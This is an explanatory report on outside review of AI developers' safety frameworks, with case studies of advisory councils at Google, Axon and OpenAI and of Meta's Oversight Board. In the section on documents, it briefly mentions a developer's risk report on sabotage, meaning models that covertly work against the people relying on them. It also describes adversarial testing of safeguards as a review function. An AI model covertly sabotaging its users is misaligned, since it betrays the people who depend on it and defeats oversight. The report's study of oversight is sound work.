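# Outside review of AI companies' safety, security and behaviour policies: the forms it takes and what it has achieved

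## What is reviewed, who reviews it, and how to tell whether it helped

The companies that develop the most capable AI models write their own safety rules. They decide which abilities in a model would be dangerous, how to test for them, how to protect the model from theft, and how it should treat the people who use it. Outside review means that someone other than the developer or its customers advises on those rules, tests the models, or checks the company's claims about them. The reviewer can be anything from an advisory board with no powers to an auditor that the company must admit by law.

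Outside review of these policies is new because the policies themselves are new. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, first proposed them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one.

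### The documents

The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer names the capabilities it regards as dangerous and says what it will do when a model reaches them. A model reaches one threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI calls this level High and promises not to deploy a model that reaches it until safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised the risk, with OpenAI itself judging what is sufficient.

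A risk report covers particular models, whereas a framework is general. In the report, the developer argues, with evidence, that the risk from those models is at a stated level. Anthropic has published one on sabotage, the danger that its models covertly work against the people who rely on them.

Behaviour policies govern how a model should act and what users may do with it. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, puts the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then instructions from users.

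Finally, security controls keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up. METR found commitments to protect the weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks. OpenAI, for example, promises security controls for a High model both during development and after release. Companies usually keep the details secret, for good reason, so outsiders who have only the public text can say little about whether the controls are adequate.

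### Four questions for a reviewer

Anyone with the published text can try to judge whether the policy is good, meaning whether it covers the right dangers, sets its thresholds low enough and commits the company to anything definite.

It is harder to judge whether the evidence is sound. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A high score might show that a model could help build a weapon, or only that it knows general microbiology. A reviewer needs the test questions and the scoring rules to tell which.

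One kind of review checks whether a company followed its own policy. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. Outsiders could see that lapse, but they would not be able to see most others. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check adherence, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to do so. Such checks are still rare, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessment of compliance as limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists.

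There remains the question of whether the safeguards work, which a reviewer settles by trying to get past them.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a good answer to the others. A company can fully comply with a lax policy, and a well-written policy can rely on tests that measure the wrong thing.

### Kinds of review

Advice is the loosest form of review, because the company is free to use or ignore the outsiders' opinion. In a methodology review, outsiders criticise the design of the company's tests without rerunning them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing this early, while the company can still change the design, but acknowledges that it cannot catch mistakes the company later makes in carrying out the tests. In testing, outsiders run the model themselves.

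An audit is more demanding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company. An audit may involve both, and it requires a qualified party to work systematically from evidence to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. For frontier AI, the paper adds that the auditor must see non-public information. Certification goes further and awards a mark that buyers can rely on without reading the report, as the product-testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories does.

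Auditors in other trades also sort reviews by who does them. A first-party review is a company checking itself, a second-party review is a customer checking its supplier, and a third-party review is done by someone who is neither. A third-party reviewer isn't necessarily disinterested, because competitors also count as third parties. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have assessed each other's systems.

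The Frontier Model Forum instead classifies outside work by its use to the developer, and distinguishes three functions:

- Confirmation: outsiders examine the developer's own assessment. They may re-run its tests (replication), review its methods, or follow the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe (holistic review).
- Robustness: outsiders apply methods of their own choosing to see whether the safety claims survive. This includes adversarial testing, in which they attack the safeguards as a malicious user would.
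- Supplementation: outsiders lend expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance biologists who help design a test.

The scheme is useful, but its purpose is to help developers assess their models. Supplementation is hardly a check, since the outsiders build part of what a reviewer would later examine. The Forum also allows sufficiently independent employees of the developer to do some of the robustness work. It expressly excludes wider auditing and regulatory compliance, so the classification is little help in judging whether a company kept its promises or whether the promises were any good.

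### Six features that separate strong arrangements from weak ones

People often call any outside tester an auditor, but in an early statement METR denied having audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. Its reasons make a good checklist, and the table checks the GPT-4 work for six features. The team did that work while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit.

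| Feature | What can go wrong | The GPT-4 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | The company picks a lenient one | OpenAI, as part of its own expert testing |
| Who pays | The reviewer fears losing a client | METR reports taking no company funding, but companies gave it computing credits |
| What access the reviewer gets | Problems stay out of view | Several early versions; no fine-tuning (further training) and no final model |
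| Who controls publication | The public hears only good news | The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to release its findings |
| When the review comes | The findings arrive too late or concern the wrong model | Before release, on versions less capable than the released one |
| What follows from a bad finding | The company ignores it | No formal expectation that the findings would inform deployment |

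METR's position has since changed. Brundage and colleagues count its review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first frontier AI audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR employees are among the paper's many authors, so this classification is not independent.

Who pays the reviewer is the feature with the longest record in other fields. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Donations pay for most of METR's work, and METR accepts no funding from AI companies. But it uses large amounts of free model access from them, and a reviewer has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that can end its access at any time.

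Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary customer can. A few government institutes had seen more, including internal documents and the model's written reasoning. The paper also found a pattern of confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

A company may have the right to redact non-public information from a report, or to veto its publication. Redaction can protect real secrets, including details that would help someone build a weapon. A veto does more damage because readers cannot know how many unfavourable reports were never published, which makes the favourable ones hard to interpret.

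Developers constantly update their systems after release, often without giving reviewers access to the new version, so even a careful finding may hold for only a few weeks.

### Evidence that a review improved a policy

A review arrangement can do well on all six features and still change nothing. To show that it had an effect, one needs to know what the company did before and after the review, and have some idea of what it would have done anyway. Four kinds of evidence are available, all weaker than one would like.

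The most direct way to tell whether a review helped is to compare the text before and after it. But outsiders seldom see the draft that the reviewer saw, and drafts also change for other reasons. xAI, unusually, published its draft of February 2025, which contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final version, from August, no longer had them.

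When drafts are not available, reviewers can compare successive published versions. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and checked whether readers could learn what had changed from the company's own account of each revision. For 64% of material changes, they could not. That figure falls to 30% if it excludes changes where the company named the general class of commitment but not the substance or direction of the change. Leaving aside newly added commitments, 75% of the changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, one Google DeepMind threshold had given doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as its example. The company replaced it with one that mentions only "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

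So a company's own summary is a poor guide to what a reviewer achieved, and lately, most changes have weakened the policies. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding, no second person coded independently of Zhu, and the models disagreed fairly often on which changes a company had announced fully and which only in part. The finding that most changes weakened the policies held up better when other models did the coding.

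Recommendation uptake, the share of a reviewer's recommendations that the company can be shown to have carried out, comes closer to showing cause and effect. Measuring it requires a published list of recommendations and evidence of what the company did about each. But a clearer definition counts as much as a promise to halt development, and companies will tend to accept the easy recommendations. Some accepted recommendations will be things the company already planned to do. Reviewers can also raise the figure by asking for less. Documentation that one serious finding led to a fix is probably better evidence that a review helped than a high uptake figure. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and the developers then addressed them, although those fixes were to products, not policies.

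Grading policies against set criteria is more systematic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion is scored from 0% (absent) to 100% (exemplary), and a commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider".

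Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. These are low marks against a deliberately ambitious standard, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting practices that others already use. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

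Grades like these measure what a company has written. Stelling and colleagues say they check whether a process appears in the framework, not whether it is well designed or whether anyone follows it. A company that commits to outside auditing gains points for the commitment, even if it chooses a weak auditor. This makes the scores hard to use for judging outside review, because hiring a reviewer can raise the grade before the reviewer has done anything. The graders may also have a stake, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. That result might show that outside help works, or that SaferAI's helpers and its graders favour the same things.

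Scores also go out of date. The 34% score was for version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the new version: 56 commitments weakened, removed or relocated, 4 strengthened and 26 added.

Graders also disagree with one another. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety frameworks of nine companies, from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Its panel used public data and information the companies supplied. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, four of the nine did not answer the institute's survey, and Mistral objected that the criteria do not suit a developer of open models.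 If a company's score rises by a few points after a review, the cause could easily be a different grader or rubric.

The remaining approach is to compare reviewed companies with unreviewed ones. Since review is mostly voluntary, the companies that invite it are likely to be the ones that already took safety more seriously, or at least wrote more about it. Anthropic leads both rankings and was also early to promise compliance reviews, but we can't tell from the scores whether review raised them or Anthropic would have led anyway. The comparison is also difficult because there are only about a dozen companies, they copy from one another, and new laws affect many of them at the same time.

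Changes over time among the reviewed companies give a little evidence of whether review helps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. All four had worked with METR on pilot risk assessments. Such outside contact evidently did not stop the retreat. It may have slowed it, but no unreviewed company is similar enough to these four for a comparison to show whether it did.

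## Advisory councils at Google, Axon and OpenAI

Advisory councils have the least power of any outside reviewer. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, makes rulings on individual posts that the company must follow. The effect of a single piece of advice is easier to trace than the effect of review on a whole company, because one can compare what the outsiders recommended with what the company did next.

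Google, the police-equipment maker Axon and OpenAI have each set up an advisory council. Axon does not build frontier AI models, but its case is the most informative. Its board worked for four years and described in detail how it operated, and the company accepted some of its advice and rejected some.

### Google's council

Google adopted its AI Principles in June 2018, after a backlash over Project Maven, its contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. 9to5Google (2019) reported that an internal "responsible innovation team" made the initial assessments under the principles, and that senior experts and a council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases.

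On 26 March 2019 Google added an outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google executive Kent Walker named its eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former American deputy secretary of state William Burns, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google wanted them to consider hard questions that arose under its principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It planned four meetings in 2019, starting in April, and a public report summarising the discussions.

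This was a loose mandate. Walker did not commit Google to consult the council before any particular decision, show it internal documents or respond to its advice. At the launch he said the company wanted to "see what agenda they want to set" (Reuters, 2019). The freedom to set an agenda has some value, but outsiders can only put a product on it if they know the company is considering that product.

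The council never got that far, because a dispute broke out over its membership. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. Fortune (2019) reported that they objected to what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views. Almost a thousand people signed, including Google staff, academics and others in the industry, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. Walker wrote that it could not function as the company had wanted "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

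The episode is more useful as evidence about how to select members than about whether Google would have taken the council's advice, which nobody can judge from it. Google announced a finished list of members, so people who objected to a name could do so only in public, after the announcement. Consulting on the names first might have helped, though people who disagreed about James would probably also have disagreed about what a balanced council looks like. Google could also have replaced one member and kept the rest. Instead it dissolved the council with a note on its blog, which it could do because the council did not exist independently of the company.

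### How Axon's board worked

Axon, formerly Taser, sells electroshock weapons and body cameras to police forces. Its AI ethics board, launched in April 2018, also faced a backlash before its first meeting, as Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*. At the time, chief executive Rick Smith said that Axon was not developing face recognition for its cameras but had it "under active consideration". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 42 civil rights, technology and privacy groups urged Axon to rule it out.

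Axon invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join its AI ethics board, but most declined. The board regretted their absence in its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), which also describes how members were chosen and paid. Axon chose the first members. They suggested later ones, whom the board ratified. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in AI, privacy, law enforcement and civil liberties. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, up to a total of $15,000. Some declined the meeting fee or gave it away. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University that drafted the board's agendas and helped prepare its report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

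The members met Smith and his product staff for about two days at a time, sent written questions to engineers, and reported that Axon had always provided the information they asked for. One member served as a contact for employees with ethical concerns. At first, Axon filled much of the meetings with presentations, and in one case the board learned about a product shortly before the meeting where it was due to discuss it. Axon then began to send briefings in advance and plan meetings around its development schedule. The members thought early involvement was essential because a company can change a design cheaply before it has built the product.

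Board members also signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They had to keep quiet about products in development but could speak freely about a product once Axon made it public. If Axon dropped a product, the information stayed confidential. These terms were less restrictive than a publication veto, but members still needed permission to tell anyone that they had persuaded Axon to abandon an idea early. They expected to have most influence at that stage, so the public record may well understate what the board achieved. As far as the members knew, Axon gave permission whenever journalists' questions touched on confidential matters.

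The board assessed products one specific use at a time. It described the use, looked for benefits, then for harms, and then considered design features that might improve the balance. To judge the benefits, members asked what problem the product would solve, how certain it was to solve that problem, and how people might get around the product. If they found no meaningful benefit, they could end the assessment there, as they did for some proposed uses. To judge the harms, they asked about misuse, additional arrests, privacy, racial disparities and the chance that police would gradually extend the product to other purposes.

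### The advice on face recognition

The board spent more time on face recognition than on anything else in its first year. It was concerned about face matching, which identifies a person by comparing a face with those in a database. Axon was researching related techniques that detect whether a face is present and find the same face again within one video. It wanted to use them in a tool that helps police redact footage before releasing it. The board supported the tool because expensive redaction discourages forces from releasing footage.

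The board concluded that face matching was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made more errors with women than men, young people than older people, and people of colour than white people. A false match is especially dangerous when a police officer acts on it. Members also worried that accurate systems would make it much easier for governments to follow people's daily lives. They left open whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be justifiable. They asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products for the time being, either for its cameras or for Axon Evidence, its online evidence service, and to reply publicly.

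The Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* announced the report and Axon's agreement together, so Axon must have agreed before the report was published. In a statement quoted by Complex, Smith said Axon would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time".

The Policing Project writes in *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board* that Axon agreed to the board's request, but Smith's sentence is narrower than that request. The board had asked Axon not to develop face matching, and Smith promised only not to sell it. He mentioned body cameras but not Axon Evidence, and the words "at this time" left him free to change his mind.

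There is still reasonable evidence that the board made a difference. In 2018 Smith was openly considering face recognition, and a year later he declined it, citing the board's recommendation. But Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so the company gave up a possible product rather than one with customers and revenue. The 42 groups had also demanded a ban before the board first met, and Smith himself mentioned technical limitations. The board probably helped move Axon from considering face recognition to publicly declining it, which is a real but modest achievement.

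Members later pointed to other results. Axon trained its employees on implicit bias at their suggestion, withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, and set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. Licence-plate readers, cameras that record passing vehicles, were a harder test because Axon had already announced that it would make them. The board wrote its second report about them and called for regulation of the whole industry, The ALI Adviser reported. Members later said their influence had led Axon to support such legislation.

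### The Taser drone

In spring 2022 Axon's AI Ethics Board considered a small trial in which police would use a drone carrying a Taser only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The members voted 8–4 against the trial, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Since Axon was free to go ahead anyway, they also told the company what controls a responsible trial would need, and they began work on a public report.

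In May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a far larger plan. It wanted to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surround these sites with cameras that could stream live video, and use AI surveillance to activate the drones. Smith said it was time "to make this technology a reality" and to begin a public discussion of how to introduce it ethically (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*).

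The members had pleaded with Axon before the announcement to pull back. When they then criticised the plan in public, Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead because the drone could save lives, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). On 6 June nine members resigned from the board, which had 13 members according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Smith announced the same day that Axon was "pausing work on this project", a statement also quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

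In their statement, the nine wrote that they had always understood their role as advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and had proposed persistent, real-time surveillance, which the board had warned against for years. They also thought the drone had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, which is the kind of failure that the second step of their assessment method would have caught.

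### What differed between Axon's two decisions

| | Face recognition, 2019 | Taser drone, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What Axon stood to lose | A possible future product | A project that its chief executive was promoting |
| Consultation | Several meetings and a subcommittee | A vote on a narrow trial, then a much larger plan without the promised consultation |
| Agreement on the board | The full board supported the report | 8–4 against the narrow trial |
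| Public report | Appeared together with Axon's answer | Members had only begun to write it |
| Axon's first response | Accepted most of the advice on body cameras | Announced the larger plan |

The most important difference seems to be how much Axon would have to give up in each case. It could decline face matching without stopping any current work, but Smith saw the drone as a way to prevent mass killings and said so publicly within days of one.

 

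Haste may also be part of the explanation. The board had about a year to discuss face recognition, while the shooting gave Smith a reason to act at once. The split vote probably explains less. Nine members resigned although only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one member who had not opposed the trial resigned over the larger plan. The two decisions differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive, but the case of the licence-plate readers also suggests that Axon listened more readily to advice on how to sell a product than to advice not to pursue it.

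### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), it asked members to advise it, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. It also stated the limit of their power: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

The council began with eight experts, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. They came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and several specialised in young people's development. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* noted, citing Ars Technica, that none specialised in suicide prevention. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's page lists six members and gives no reason for the change.

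OpenAI promised regular check-ins and meetings with its council on how its models should behave in sensitive situations. It had already consulted some of the members informally about parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager is in distress, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages. The members did influence a product, but on matters where the company had asked for help and had little reason to resist.

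The announcement gives much less detail about the council's rights than Axon's board published about its own. OpenAI gave no terms for pay, access to internal documents or early notice of products. It also did not promise to let members publish their advice or to respond to them.

### The dispute over adult mode

The first serious disagreement concerned erotica. OpenAI had banned it in late 2021, after executives found earlier that year that AI Dungeon, a customer's text game running on its models, sometimes led users into violent sexual scenes they had not asked for. In 2024 some employees and executives proposed sexual products, but colleagues objected that OpenAI was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the proposals did not go ahead. This history comes from *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated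 by Hindustan Times.

Chief executive Sam Altman revived the idea in a post on X in October 2025. He did so hours after OpenAI had introduced its council and without warning his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that the company was not the world's "moral police", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. Some OpenAI employees made a related argument, that people had once used the same logic to ban discussion of LGBT topics.

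OpenAI told the council's members that it was going ahead despite their strong reservations. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the members were "unanimous—and furious" at a meeting in January 2026. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. One member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

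These accounts come from unnamed people, and the details vary. The Decoder wrote that the members voted unanimously against the feature, but the Journal's account mentions no vote. Without published minutes or advice, outsiders cannot tell whether the council took a formal position or its members only objected during the meeting.

The Journal's sources said that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let about 12 million of them through. OpenAI responded that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

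OpenAI kept the plan after the January meeting but postponed the launch in early March, saying that it was giving priority to other products and still intended to release the feature. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relayed the reasons. Engineers had trouble getting models to produce erotica without producing illegal material. Some employees doubted that the feature suited the company's mission, and some investors thought the likely revenue too small for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions remained in force.

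The council got the outcome it wanted, but it is hard to credit the council with much of it. OpenAI heard the objections in January and was still planning a launch in March. Either the technical failures or the investors' doubts could have been enough to stop it, and employees had stopped similar ideas in 2024, when there was no council. The one sign that the advice had some effect is that OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Emotional attachment was one of the council's main concerns, but OpenAI's own staff were concerned about it too.

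### Clinicians who test ChatGPT's replies

Separately from the council, clinicians in what OpenAI calls its Global Physician Network work on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. They cover psychiatry, psychology, paediatrics and crisis intervention. OpenAI says they help shape the model's behaviour and the company's policies, and test the model's responses to realistic situations. By September 2025 more than 90 physicians from 30 countries had contributed, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI’s mental health roadmap*, which drew on an OpenAI announcement.

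OpenAI could learn more from this work than from a council meeting, because clinicians who read actual replies can find failures that nobody predicted. But the number of clinicians is the company's own figure and doesn't measure quality. To show that a new model is better, OpenAI would need clinicians to grade the old and new models' replies to the same messages, preferably without knowing which model wrote each reply. It would also need to show how often the clinicians agreed with one another.

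Even if a model's replies were good on average, some doubt would remain, since a rare bad reply to a suicidal person can do great harm. A Stanford AI researcher made this point in an August 2026 article on whether ChatGPT had improved for users with mental health problems. The researcher said that a model's behaviour can be described statistically, but that it is much harder to promise it won't be bad in surprising ways (quoted in Bridgehead Communications' *AI researcher and professor at Stanford University*).

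Outsiders who test a product independently can reach less favourable conclusions. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that its safeguards did not work as the company had promised. OpenAI had consulted council members on protections for teenagers, but advising on which protections to build does not test whether they work.

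### Is resignation a council's only sanction?

A council that cannot bind the company can still withdraw its endorsement, and the drone affair suggests that this may be the only pressure it has. A vote, private pleas and public criticism did not stop Smith, but he paused the project on the day nine members resigned. Other critics may also have influenced him over those few days, but the timing makes the resignations the most likely cause.

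Yet Axon's board had been using other kinds of pressure for years. It published its advice on face recognition and asked Axon to respond publicly, which made it awkward for the company to stay silent. On licence-plate readers, it appealed to legislators, who could regulate both Axon and its competitors. The members also saw it as part of their job to tell the public and policymakers what police-technology companies were considering. They relied on rights that Axon had granted them to do all this, above all the right to speak about a product once it was public.

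OpenAI announced no such rights for its council, and the members' objections reached the public through unnamed sources, after the company had already postponed the feature. Leaks are a kind of sanction, but an unreliable one, and a company that fears them may tell its advisers less. Experts can also refuse to join, as most of the advocates Axon invited did. Their refusal pushed the board to look harder for members with different backgrounds, but it deprived the board of their expertise.

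Resignation has a similar drawback. The nine who left Axon's board could no longer see products in development or object to the next one. They also didn't secure a lasting commitment, since Smith had only paused the drone project. Axon later bought a maker of military drones, as Reilly reported in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

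## Meta's Oversight Board

Google, Axon and OpenAI could all ignore their councils. Meta gave up some of that freedom when it created its Oversight Board, which began accepting cases in October 2020. The Board can order Meta to remove or restore a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta must reply publicly when the Board recommends a change to its rules. The Board reviews how Meta moderates posts and has no authority over how the company tests its AI models. Its record is still useful because the Board's recommendations and Meta's answers are published, and many recent recommendations concern AI-made content.

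### How the Board works

Meta funds the Board through a trust. The company, then called Facebook, put in $130 million at the start and cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. The trust confirms and removes Board members, and owns the company that runs the Board.

Meta had a large part in choosing the first members. The company and four co-chairs jointly picked the other sixteen, and the company announced all twenty in May 2020. These first members included former judges, human rights lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark. Outsiders can now propose candidates through a website run by a law firm.

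Users who disagree with Meta's decision on a post can appeal to the Board after going through the company's own appeals. Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear, a panel of five members prepares each decision, and a majority of the whole Board must approve it. Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so would break the law. It must also consider whether it can treat identical posts in a similar context the same way, as the Oversight Board explained in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024).

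When the Board rules on a case, it can also recommend changes to Meta's policies or their enforcement. These recommendations are not binding, but Meta has promised to answer each one within 60 days and lists them in a public table, *Oversight Board recommendations*. Meta can also ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion, which addresses a general question instead of a particular post.

The Board depends on Meta for inside information. In the Biden case, Meta answered all eight of the Board's written questions. In 2021, however, the Board complained that Meta had not told it everything about XCheck, a programme that exempted prominent users from some of the rules. The Board publishes its own decisions, so Meta cannot secretly set aside one it dislikes.

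### The altered video of President Biden

In October 2022 Joe Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter. At her direction he placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, then kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that looped the moment of contact, so that Biden appeared to be touching her inappropriately, with a caption calling him a "sick pedophile". Another user reported the clip. Meta closed the report automatically, and a human reviewer rejected the user's appeal. The user then appealed to the Board.

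Meta's 2020 manipulated-media rule banned a video only if it was made or altered with AI, showed a person saying words they never said, and would probably mislead an average viewer. The Biden clip showed an act instead of speech, and its maker had not used AI.

On 5 February 2024 the Board therefore upheld Meta's decision to leave the clip up, although a minority of members wanted it removed. But the Board called the rule incoherent, because a crude edit can mislead people just as effectively as an AI-made fake, and fake audio may be even harder to spot than fake video. Members also argued that preventing people from being misled is not enough to justify restricting speech, and that Meta had to name a harm, such as interference with voting. They thought removing a fake could feed suspicions of a cover-up, whereas a label would warn viewers and leave the post in place.

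The Board made three recommendations. Meta replied 60 days later on its page *Altered Video of President Biden* and classed all three as "implementing in full". The table compares each recommendation with what Meta promised.

| What the Board asked for | What Meta adopted | What Meta left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cover audio, and acts as well as speech, whatever method the maker used | Labels for AI-made video, audio and images | Routine labels for fakes made without AI |
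| Define in a single policy which harms the rule should prevent | One section in its misinformation rules, with a more prominent label for content likely to deceive the public on an important matter | A clear harm beyond the deception itself |
| Stop removing fakes that break no other rule, and label every identical copy | Labels from May 2024 and an end to such removals in July | A commitment to label every identical copy |

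"In full" was an overstatement. Meta attaches its ordinary label when it detects technical signals that AI tools leave in a file, or when the uploader discloses the use of AI. The Biden clip would have had neither. Meta's more prominent label can cover fakes made by other means, but Meta applies it at its discretion and only where the risk of deception is particularly high. A clip with fewer than 30 views would be unlikely to get it.

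The Board raised the issue of identical copies again in 2025, after a case about manipulated audio. Meta said that August it would partly implement the recommendation. The Board had also asked for a count of labels in the first 90 days. Meta has since published figures in *Labeling AI Content*, but they cover only labels that users saw or clicked on, and Meta warns that its labelling method is still changing.

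Meta went further than the Board had asked by including photographs in its labelling. Members had advised leaving them out for the time being, because Meta would probably catch only some of the fakes and people might then trust any picture without a label. Photographers objected when minor edits got their pictures labelled "Made with AI", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024 and revised the system again in September.

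Meta would probably have introduced labels without the Board. It had started reviewing its rule in spring 2023 and told the Board during the case that it planned an update. It also consulted more than 120 outside people and organisations and surveyed over 23,000 members of the public, 82% of whom wanted warning labels on AI-made content that shows people saying things they never said. The Board more plausibly influenced the decision to stop removing fakes, since Meta cited the Board's recommendation as one of the reasons. That recommendation was also fairly easy to accept, because it meant taking down less.

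### Later rulings on AI-made content

The Board later criticised Meta's new labels. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page posted an AI-made video that falsely showed badly damaged buildings in Haifa. Meta left it up without a high-risk label. The Board overruled Meta in March 2026 and called its labelling "neither robust nor comprehensive enough", according to The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war*. It also found that Meta recorded the origin of content inconsistently, even for content from its own AI tools.

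Meta answered seven recommendations on these problems on 8 May 2026 and accepted none of them in full. It agreed to do part of what the Board wanted on detection tools, watermarks for its own AI's output, and showing users where a file came from. It was still considering whether to use high-risk labels more often and publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use. It claimed it already reviewed misinformation during crises the way the Board wanted. It refused to write a separate rule for AI-made content.

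In September the Board ruled on two more deepfakes and called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026). One video imitated a Scottish politician's face and voice to fabricate a statement about refugees. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board found that the video was hate speech and that Meta should have removed it. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that Meta had not even labelled it, because the uploader had not disclosed the use of AI. Relying on disclosure is a serious weakness in the system Meta adopted in 2024, because people who want to deceive others have little reason to disclose that they used AI.

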